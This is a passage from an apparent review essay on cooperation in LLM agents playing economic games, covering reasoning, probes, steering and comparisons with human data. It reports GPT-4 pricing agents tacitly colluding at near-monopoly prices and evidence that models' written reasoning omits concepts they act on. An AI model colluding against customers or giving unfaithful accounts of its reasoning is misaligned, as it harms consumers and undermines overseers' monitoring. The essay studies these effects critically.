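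Written reasoning can also repeat the prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays its bid, so they all gain if they all bid less. Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' chains of thought that fairness is central to their cooperation. But the prompt for cooperative play included a "Key Insight for Collaboration", which explained the benefit of lower bids. The prompt also advised agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.

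In the printed chain of thought, the agent credits its profit to a "Key Insight". It decides to keep bidding 0.1 against an opponent that bids 0.2, because its profit of 0.57 is higher than the 0.50 it earned before. It does not consider that a bid of about 0.43 would earn 0.94 against the same opponent in that round. Much of the strategy came from the prompt, even though the text looks like strategic reasoning.

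### Switching reasoning on

If reasoning affects cooperation, the cooperation rate should change when a model starts or stops reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested this with GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game. Each of four players had 100 points, and contributions were doubled and split equally among them, so a player who contributed all 100 points got only 50 back from that contribution.

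GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. With five or six written reasoning steps, its contribution rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it was 33 per cent. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. Confusion might explain some of the decline, but not all of it, because random answers would give a rate well above 33 per cent.

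Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running 100 trials per game. The table shows how many trials ended in cooperation, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

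They also had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. When two of each played together, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and cooperation in the group settled below 50 per cent.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose to join either a group that could reward and punish its members or one that could not, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 before dividing it. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) on average. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini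 at its highest reasoning effort.

Most of these comparisons are between different models, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares reasoning and conventional models over 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and notes that they also differ in training data, size and safety tuning. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, all the models had to justify their decisions in words, so even the conventional ones wrote some text along with their answers.

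Comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning give mixed results. GPT-4o cooperated much less when it wrote out steps before acting, but extended thinking hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. Affonso tested 25 models (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 2026) and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 per cent. Across all the models, the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning capability did. Newer models also defected without reasoning in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games.

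### A habit or a textbook answer

Li and Shirado suggest that models give by habit because developers train them to behave prosocially, and that reasoning overrides this habit. They compare this with a disputed finding that people who decide quickly contribute more than people who take their time. Alternatively, a model that writes before it acts may recall the textbook argument for defecting, as GPT-4o recalled textbook payoffs in Ong's experiment.

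The prompts in both 2025 studies never state a goal, so the models could have recalled one. Li and Shirado's prompt describes the points but doesn't ask the model to earn as many as possible. In one trial, GPT-4o's five reasoning steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the selfish goal came from the reasoning. A textbook analysis of this game also assumes self-interest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' justifications. Agents whose contributions declined over time cited Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents that became more cooperative.

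Results from Liu and colleagues are better evidence that reasoning can make an agent respond to incentives. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B always contributed in their public goods game, apparently out of habit, whether it saw no past rounds or two. With reasoning, it almost always contributed when it saw two past rounds but almost never when it saw none, where a self-interested player has no reason to contribute. However, a prompt without any history also resembles the textbook single-round game, so the model could have been recalling the textbook answer.

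Under either explanation, cooperation without reasoning need not come from kindness. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print a rationale in which Llama-3.3-70B contributes all 20 tokens to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But if all seven agents are in the same group, each token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so contributing by itself lowers the model's payoff. The rationale also includes the hope that others will reward the model, which is a sensible reason, but the claim about its own payoff is the kind of confusion that Andreoni looked for in people.

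Changing the payoffs would help separate calculation from recall. If Li and Shirado's pot multiplied contributions by five instead of two, a contributor would get back 125 points for the 100 it put in, whatever the others did. A model that calculates should then contribute more when it reasons, while a model that recalls the argument against contributing would still keep its points.

### Editing the plans of pricing agents

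Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, went further and edited what agents had written. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each firm can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. This is a social dilemma for the firms, although customers lose if they cooperate. The agents could not exchange messages. After each period, each agent wrote down plans and insights, which the software copied into that agent's next prompt.

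The researchers used two prompts, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The profit prompt also told it to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead encouraged risky experiments and stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Agents with the profit prompt already knew this, because they consistently said so when asked.

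With production costs set at 1, the single-period Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. In the 21 runs with the undercutting prompt, agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods. In the 21 runs with the profit prompt, they charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, most of them as something to avoid, and about 60 per cent of the 239 came from agents with the profit prompt. This is only a correlation, so the researchers reset past games to a point between periods 2 and 13, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence and deleted its insights. They then compared the agent's next price with the price it had originally set.

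| New plan | Change in price, all games | With profit prompt | With undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The edits also deleted text, which could have changed prices by itself. But both kinds of edit deleted the same text and moved prices in opposite directions, so the agents must have acted on the content of the new plans.

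This is weaker evidence that fear of price wars keeps prices high. Each edit changed the price by only about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up and came early in the game, long before the final periods in which the researchers measured high prices. Fish and colleagues argue that the matching plan had less effect under the profit prompt because that prompt already disposes agents to avoid price wars. Prices that were already higher would also have had less room to rise.

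Another of their experiments shows that agents can write much more about price wars without charging more. They changed the undercutting prompt to state that profit is better sooner than later, which should tempt a strategic agent to undercut more. The agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the agents think about it more, and that this offset the preference for early profit.

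The agents also reacted only mildly to each other. With the profit prompt, an agent whose competitor had cut its price by 0.10 lowered its own by about 0.01 on average in the next period. With the undercutting prompt, the average response was a cut of about 0.002. These responses fit a pattern of reward and punishment, but cuts this small would have done a competitor little harm.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The agents charged 1.79 on average, roughly 70 per cent of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price. So a model that reasons much more than GPT-4 also reached high prices. They checked prices and profits but didn't test edited plans, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.2's plans affect its prices in the same way.

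### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning is faithful if it describes what led to the agent's choice. Fish and colleagues cite several papers that warn against taking models' explanations at face value, including *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They also chose not to ask the agents to describe their own strategies, because earlier work had found such reports unreliable.

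Researchers can test faithfulness in several ways:

- They can cut the reasoning short and ask for the choice at once. If the choice stays the same, the missing part was probably unnecessary.
- They can insert an error, such as a wrong payoff, and check whether the choice follows it.
- They can replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length, to check whether the content matters or only the extra text.
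- They can add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the choice.

Suppose an agent writes that it will cooperate because another round is likely. The experimenter changes "likely" to "unlikely" and lets the agent continue from there. If it still cooperates, the written reasoning may not have affected its choice, or the agent may have detected that the edit contradicts the probability in the prompt. Changing the prompt alone, the reasoning alone, and then both would show which one the agent follows.

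An agent can pass these tests and still leave an important cause of its behavior out of what it writes. The pricing agents acted on the plans that Fish and colleagues gave them, but their own plans may not have included every reason for their prices. Switching between the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt changed prices considerably, yet fewer than three sentences in a thousand explicitly mentioned price wars.

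The results of switching reasoning on and off limit how much of an agent's behaviour its written reasons can explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in at least 93 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials with or without extended thinking, so the reasons it writes while thinking can account for very little of its cooperation. Reasoning had a large effect on GPT-4o's choices, so the content of that reasoning deserves more attention.

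Many claims about strategic reasoning rest on text that nobody has edited to test whether it affects the agent's action, including the rationales that Payne and Alloui-Cros coded for mentions of the horizon. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation through the ninth of ten rounds, then switch to words such as "defect" in the last, when Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation falls to zero. The words match the behaviour, but both could follow directly from the round number in the prompt. An experimenter could give the model its ninth-round reasoning, with the round number removed, in round ten and see whether it still defects. Deleting one sentence at a time while recording the model's activations would show more precisely which parts of the reasoning it uses.

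## What happens inside the model before it acts

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its choice. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download and run, researchers can also examine its internal computations while it plays.

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list at each layer before it predicts the next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the partner defected in the last round. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. In steering, researchers change the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern, and check whether the model's choice changes.

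### From belief to action

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das, Dube and Tirapongprasert, 2026) examines how one model plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 14 billion parameters and reasons in writing before each move. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

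The prompt did not name the game or the program, but it used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It showed up to ten past rounds and put the chance of another round at 70 per cent. With that chance of continuing, a self-interested player should cooperate with tit-for-tat, and with grim trigger until the first defection, but defect against the other three programs.

The researchers cut the reasoning off after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies is the opponent using, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability of each answer. The table compares these probabilities, in per cent, before the first sentence of reasoning and after the last. The cooperation figures are converted from the published probabilities of taking the best action, and the best action against grim trigger changes during the game.

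| Opponent | Strategy named correctly | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 → 88 | 73 → 17 |
| Always defects | 91 → 96 | 66 → 6 |
| Random | 0 → 26 | 68 → 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 → 51 | 71 → 35 |
| Grim trigger | 10 → 21 | – |

Before it reasoned, the model leaned towards cooperation at nearly the same rate whichever partner it was playing. Reasoning usually changed that lean to defection, which was the right choice against the first three programs but the wrong one against tit-for-tat. The model's final choices still fitted the partner better than its initial lean did, because it cooperated most with tit-for-tat, though only about a third of the time.

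The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its action. In the median case, the belief stopped changing 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against the program that always defects, 40 per cent against the one that always cooperates, 67 per cent against the random one, 82 per cent against grim trigger and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. The action settled at 98 per cent. Small movements in the probability also count as changes, so the model didn't always decide at the last moment. In one round against the program that always cooperates, the belief settled about halfway through, and the action swung to defection as little as five sentences later and stayed there.

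Das and Dube also found that, against every opponent, a change in belief predicted the next change in action better than a change in action predicted the next change in belief. The gap between the standardised coefficients ranged from 0.032 against grim trigger to 0.168 against the program that always cooperates.

This order doesn't prove that the belief caused the action. The same evidence in the record could have changed both, one faster than the other. The prompt may also have set the order, because its instructions were to think about "what your opponent is likely to do" and then about the model's own best action. A model that followed them would discuss the opponent first, whatever determined its choice. The model also didn't always need a correct belief to favour the best action. It identified the random program only 26 per cent of the time but gave defection, the best action, a probability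 of 87 per cent.

### Losing the right answer

In about half the rounds it played against tit-for-tat, the model ended up misidentifying its opponent's strategy. In 94.6 per cent of those rounds, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one example, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed near 100 per cent from about sentence 50 of the reasoning until sentence 67, when the model went back to one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75, that probability had fallen to almost zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

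The figure may overstate what the model knew, because holding the right answer at one point among dozens is a weak test. Tit-for-tat was already the model's answer in 49 per cent of rounds before it reasoned, and in the example its belief swung between extremes several times. The evidence was also poor in many rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a program that always defects.

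Even so, defecting for good was a mistake unless the model was fairly sure that its opponent would always defect. Suppose both players have defected in every visible round, and the opponent is either tit-for-tat or a program that always defects. Defecting for good is worth 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. Cooperating now earns nothing in this round, but tit-for-tat would then return to cooperation, so the move would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. Against the other program it would be worth 0.7 × 3.3, or about 2.3. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the player thinks the chance of tit-for-tat is above roughly 21 per cent.

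Das and Dube tested which sentences mattered by deleting one at a time and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted across the sentences that followed. They linked two sentences if the shift was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart. In the round against the program that always cooperates, several sentences interpreting the record separately supported the belief, and a chain of sentences then led to the action. Because the later sentences stayed as the model had written them, the test measures how much less expected they become after a deletion. It doesn't show what the model would have written or chosen without the deleted sentence.

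### Words the model doesn't write

The two questions measure only what the model would answer. Das and Dube used a Jacobian lens to look for ideas that the model never puts into words. The lens estimates how the activations in each layer tend to affect later output, and turns those activations into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce.

In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared among the lens's top 20 candidate words 605 tokens before the model wrote it. The researchers tracked seven groups of words on this list across all games. Words such as "vulnerable" and "sucker" appeared on the list but not in the text in 97 per cent of rounds. The share was 74 per cent for words about exploitation, 71 per cent for words about punishment and only 2 per cent for words about reciprocity.

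So the written reasoning was incomplete, and what it omitted sounds like fear of being cheated, but the readings are too coarse to establish that. Exploitation words were common against the program that always cooperates, where the model was usually the exploiter, and the word doesn't indicate who exploits whom. Words about punishment appeared most often against the random program, which punishes nobody. Das and Dube didn't test whether removing these concepts from the activations changes the choice, but they suggest doing so next. They studied only one fairly small model playing fixed programs, so larger models, or models playing each other, may behave differently.

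### Whether the payoffs reach the choice

Searching a model's activations for the payoffs is a more direct way to look for strategic reasoning. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open models play 144 two-player games once each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each game, they calculated how much more an action that game theory recommends would earn than the alternative if the opponent were equally likely to choose either move. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether this difference favoured the recommended action.

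The probes succeeded in all four models, but a probe could succeed by recovering a single number from the payoff table, which requires no reasoning. Ferraz and colleagues therefore checked whether a stronger internal signal went with a different choice when the actual incentive was the same. Only the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 reliably showed this link, and the effect was small, at about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of the signal. The version without that tuning made almost identical choices but showed no link.

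In every model, the probes did no better than chance at recovering the opponent's incentive from the activations. This doesn't prove that the models ignored their opponents' payoffs, because a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. But the results provide no evidence that the models reasoned about their opponents' incentives.

The partner also matters in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's private card. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* studies these games with probes and steering. According to Ferraz and colleagues, it found that models sometimes track the hidden facts more accurately than they can state them, but that these beliefs influence their actions only weakly and inconsistently. Das and Dube found a closer connection between belief and action, perhaps because their model wrote its belief down and could then read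 it.

### Which features move cooperation

Researchers steer a model by adding a pattern to its activations. Many get the pattern from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few patterns out of thousands. These patterns are called features, and researchers label each one by looking at the text that activates it most.

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered three small models in a Prisoner's Dilemma about investments. Choosing "project green" meant cooperating, and choosing "project blue" meant defecting. Chojnacki wrote out all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured the probability of each colour in the fourth round, first with a feature added and then with it subtracted. The table gives the average probability of defection in per cent.

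| Feature | Model | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23 | 95 |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80 | 4 |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22 | 69 |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 50 | 47 |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34 | 84 |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42 | 95 |
| Good or bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 75 | 47 |

The two largest effects in Gemma-2B came from features for the names of the options, which Chojnacki included to check that steering worked. The "environment" feature may also have worked through an option's name, since environmental projects are often called green, even though it looks like a moral concept. "Trust", which people would expect to matter most, hardly moved the choice. "Sacrifice" moved it by 47 points, but that feature also responds to text about hope, victims and opposition to violence and, like the others, does not concern the payoffs.

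Chojnacki recommends the "good or bad faith" feature for making agents safer because it changed defection by 28 percentage points, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction of the change. In the main text, adding the feature lowers defection from 75 to 47 per cent, while in the appendix and table it raises defection to 75 per cent. If the appendix is right, adding the feature to make an agent cooperate would make it defect more.

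Swapping the colours would show which features concern cooperation. If "project green" meant defection, a feature for sacrifice should still favour the cooperative option, while a feature that works through the word "green" would favour defection.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in the ultimatum game and in a lottery. Without steering, agents in the lottery preferred the gamble to a guaranteed 50 tokens once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Boosting two features related to risk lowered that threshold to between 65 and 75. In the ultimatum game, steering along the direction that a probe had learned moved the lowest offer that agents accepted within a range of about 30 to 60 tokens out of 100. An ordinary prompt describing an altruistic persona had a larger effect, and agents given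 it accepted offers of only 10.

Fan and colleagues call acceptance altruistic, but a purely selfish player would also accept any offer, because rejecting it leaves both players with nothing. They trained their probe on accepted and rejected offers, so the direction it found may represent willingness to say yes. Neither game is a social dilemma, and the results don't show that an altruism feature would make an agent cooperate in one.

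The features that the researchers found active without steering are more informative. In the ultimatum game, the most active included one for payoffs in social situations and one for game-theory concepts about cooperation and competition, so the model appears to have identified the kind of game it was playing. The altruism feature was not among the most active until the researchers boosted it, and then it became the strongest.

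### A late push from one word

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked for what makes language models cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without written reasoning, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated with copies of themselves in all 50 rounds, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B also almost always defected.

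Researchers read the layers with a logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as if they were the model's final ones and converts them into probabilities for the two actions. In Llama-3-8B, defection was more likely than cooperation through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 per cent near the end, before falling to 39 per cent at the last layer. It rose similarly in Llama-3-70B, but was still 82 per cent after the last layer. Fixing the strength of one pattern at one layer of the smaller model moved its choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation.

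The cooperation and the internal surge both persisted when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". The rescaling result is weak evidence about why the models cooperate, since a strategic reasoner should ignore rescaling too. The neutral labels provide much stronger evidence, because they removed the cooperation without changing the incentives. Without written reasoning, these models seem to cooperate because of the prompt's wording, and the effect of that wording is detectable inside the model.

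The evidence for some of this internal account is weaker. Most of the detailed measurements come from Llama-3-8B, the one model that didn't cooperate, and from prompts with artificial histories. The logit lens also compares only the two action words, so it shows a preference even at early layers, where the model may not yet be close to choosing either.

### Why steering isn't proof of use

Steering shows what can change a model's choice, but it doesn't establish that the model normally makes the choice that way. A large artificial change may trigger processes that ordinary prompts never trigger.

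Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, demonstrated the gap with a published feature that responds to names a model doesn't know. When they steered strongly with this feature, the model declined to answer 79 per cent of questions about unknown subjects, up from 33 per cent. In a separate test, setting the feature close to the highest values it takes on ordinary prompts raised that share by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The method can detect real effects, since a different pattern, for refusing instructions, changed behaviour by 29 points at a value typical of prompts that the model refuses.

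Che and Li propose three tests that use only values from ordinary prompts:

- Installation copies a feature's value from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't. It measures how far the feature is enough to produce the behaviour.
- Removal copies a value the other way, to measure how far the behaviour depends on the feature.
- Rescue changes an earlier part of the computation, then restores the feature later on, to see how much of the behaviour returns.

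Installing a pattern and removing it can have effects of very different sizes. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing one pattern reproduced 89 per cent of the difference between matched prompts, but removing it eliminated only 7 per cent. The pattern was almost sufficient to produce the behaviour but hardly necessary, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a pattern had the larger effect, eliminating 61 per cent of the difference, while installing it reproduced 27 per cent.

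Nobody has run all three tests on cooperation. Chojnacki chose steering strengths that kept the model answering "green" or "blue", but that doesn't ensure the features stayed within their normal range. The features that affected defection most when steered may therefore have little effect in an unsteered game.

### An experiment for cooperation

To find out what the model uses, an experimenter would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the incentive. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* includes 100 similar pairs of board-game positions, in which moving one opposing piece changes the best move. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both prompts could give a 60 per cent chance of another round, but the second could raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2, so that cooperation is no longer sustainable.

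The agent must cooperate more under the first prompt than under the second, or there is no response to the payoffs to explain. Suppose it cooperates 80 per cent of the time under the first and 30 per cent under the second. The experimenter would use a probe, trained on other games to detect whether cooperation is sustainable, to find a payoff signal inside the model, then copy only that signal from the first prompt to the second. If this raised cooperation under the second prompt from 30 to 70 per cent, the signal would account for 40 of the 50 percentage points separating the two.

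A second set of pairs would keep the payoffs and replace "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, to find a signal for the words. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Signal copied | If the payoffs drive cooperation | If the word drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff signal, into a prompt where cooperation is not sustainable | Cooperation rises | Little change |
| Word signal, into a prompt with neutral labels | Little change | Cooperation rises |

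An agent could show both effects, in which case their sizes would measure how much each contributes. Copying in a random pattern of the same size would test whether any disturbance that large has a similar effect. Adding 10 to every payoff would leave the differences between payoffs unchanged, so it would show whether the supposed payoff signal only tracks the size of the numbers.

The payoff signal might still represent a rule of thumb, such as "defect when mutual defection pays well". To check, the experimenter could take a signal from a pair with the same payoffs, in which the chance of another round falls from 60 to 40 per cent and cooperation becomes unsustainable because the game is likely to end sooner. If that signal also changed choices in the pairs with different payoffs, the model would be combining the payoffs and the chance of another round into one judgement, because separate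 rules for each would not produce that effect.

When a model reasons in writing, its text also carries information forward, so the experimenter would have to copy the signal before the model starts to write and then let it write freely. The same method could test the belief about the opponent that Das and Dube describe. The experimenter could use two records that differ only in whether the partner answered the agent's last cooperation with cooperation or defection. If copying the belief from one to the other changed both the reasoning and the move, that would be evidence that the belief causes both, which the order in time cannot show.

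## Comparisons with people, between models, and on public platforms

Researchers can also study cooperation without changing any of its possible causes, by comparing agents with people or other models, or by observing agents on a public website. Agents may cooperate as people do but for different reasons.

### Agents in a human experiment

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a 2012 experiment on people. In the original, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours on average, and the other was uneven, with 604 players who had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all of them. Players earned 7 points from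 each cooperating neighbour if they cooperated and 10 if they defected, and nothing from a neighbour who defected. People cooperated at similar rates in both networks, although theorists had expected the uneven one to encourage cooperation.

The agents had the same payoffs and networks as the human players, with the actions named "green" and "brown". Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models on the lattice and kept the one whose cooperation rates were closest to people's, a version of Llama 4. Like people's, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and was similar in both networks.

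With nine models to choose from, one was likely to come fairly close to the human curve, so the match on the lattice is weak evidence. The uneven network is a fairer test because it was not used to choose the model. There, the human and simulated cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.62, but any curve that drops and then flattens would have a high correlation with the human one. The correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.15.

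The prompt also described the agents' neighbours as human, although they were other agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially affected behaviour. A reasoning agent might have good reason to treat people differently from other agents, but the match with human data still depends partly on a false statement in the prompt.

### How different rules produce the same average

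Suppose three groups each cooperate 40 per cent of the time. In the first, every player cooperates at random with a probability of 0.4. In the second, 40 per cent of players always cooperate and the rest never do. In the third, a player cooperates with a probability of 0.2 plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. This group settles at 40 per cent because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The rates in the table are in per cent.

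| Invented group | Average | All neighbours cooperate | All neighbours defect | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 40 | 40 | Small |
| Always or never | 40 | 40 | 40 | Large |
| Conditional | 40 | 70 | 20 | Small |

The averages don't distinguish these groups. The rules are more useful for predicting what would happen if reliable cooperators joined each group, because only the conditional players would cooperate more in response.

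Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore also compared individuals. On the lattice, the standard deviation of cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. Chance alone could produce most of the agents' spread. For example, if identical players cooperated at random 29 per cent of the time, the agents' average, their rates over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points.

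The researchers also ranked people and agents by how often they cooperated and compared them rank by rank. On the lattice, the average gap was 10.1 points. Identical random players, set to cooperate at the average human rate, came closer, with a gap of 8.5 points. Such players also matched people more closely than the language model did in two of the other three conditions, although using the human average gave them an advantage.

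The agents also differed from people in how they responded to their neighbours. A person's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of cooperating neighbours, with one line for people who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. Among lattice agents that had just defected, the trend was the opposite of the human one.

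Replacing some agents with programs that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability often improved the match with human play. The main results use 20 per cent random programs, but on the lattice some measures improved much more at higher shares. With half the agents replaced, the rank-by-rank gap fell from 10.1 to 3.7 points. Much of this is arithmetic, because if the remaining agents still cooperated 29 per cent of the time and the programs 50 per cent, the average would be close to 40, near the human 37, and mixing two kinds of player would widen the spread. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that some people may also play without a stable strategy. But a good match is poor evidence of reasoning, since programs that ignore both payoffs and neighbours can improve it.

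### Fixed and changing partners

The human experiment included a control condition that reshuffled the network after every round. Players could not reward or punish particular neighbours in this condition, so they should cooperate less if they reason strategically. The table gives average cooperation rates as percentages.

| Network | People, fixed | People, reshuffled | Agents, fixed | Agents, reshuffled |
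|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 23.8 |
| Uneven | 40.5 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 36.1 |

People cooperated about 8 points less after reshuffling in both networks. The agents cooperated 5 points less in one and 5 points more in the other. The printed prompts do not mention reshuffling, so the agents may not have known about it. The researchers also ran most conditions only once.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, makes a similar comparison in two-player games of 100 rounds. In the human data it uses, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Of the five small open models, Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with changing partners. Phi's rate rose from 28 to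 50 per cent, almost the reverse of the human figures.

Most of these models cooperated more than people, as some of the earliest models did, but option order may be one reason. The printed prompt lists blue, the cooperative action, first, so Qwen's perfect record could equally reflect a tendency to pick the first option or a tendency to cooperate. The experiment also changed memory along with the partner, because both agents had a record of past play when the partner was fixed, but one of them had none when partners changed. The paper reports no statistical tests, so it is weak evidence that these models ignore future rounds.

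### Twenty-five models in the same games

Comparing models with one another requires no human data. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, most of them for ten rounds, in 51,906 trials. The prompts labeled the actions with random letters and shuffled their order, so neither the word "cooperate" nor a habit of picking the first option can easily explain the differences between models.

The models had similar coordination rates, from 62 to 85 per cent, and similar scores on an index of competitiveness, from 0.28 to 0.38. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in the ten games that Affonso classes as cooperation games. Not all ten are social dilemmas. In one, players decide whether to visit a bar worth visiting only if it isn't crowded.

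Cooperation also changed between generations, as the rates below show in per cent.

| Product line | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3 | GPT-4.1: 38.5 | GPT-5: 6.3 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3 | Gemini 2.5: 28.5 | Gemini 3: 56.8 |

Greater capability alone can't explain two opposite trends. Affonso attributes the shared competence to text that all developers train on, and the differences in cooperation to each developer's later training. But the trends don't hold across each company's whole range of models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

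Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, but bases this claim on descriptive comparisons rather than a formal test. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent among OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's. Both ranges are wider than the gap between any two developers' averages, so a model's developer is often a poor predictor of how much it will cooperate.

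### Whether the differences come from training

Some of the differences may come from the opponents, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its opponents do. Nine of the larger, more advanced models played only scripted programs, once per pairing, while the other 16 also played one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 was in the first group. Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, was in the second. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Opus was responding to a cooperative move in 72 per cent of rounds, and Haiku in only 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage of the time each model cooperated after each kind of move.

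| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 |

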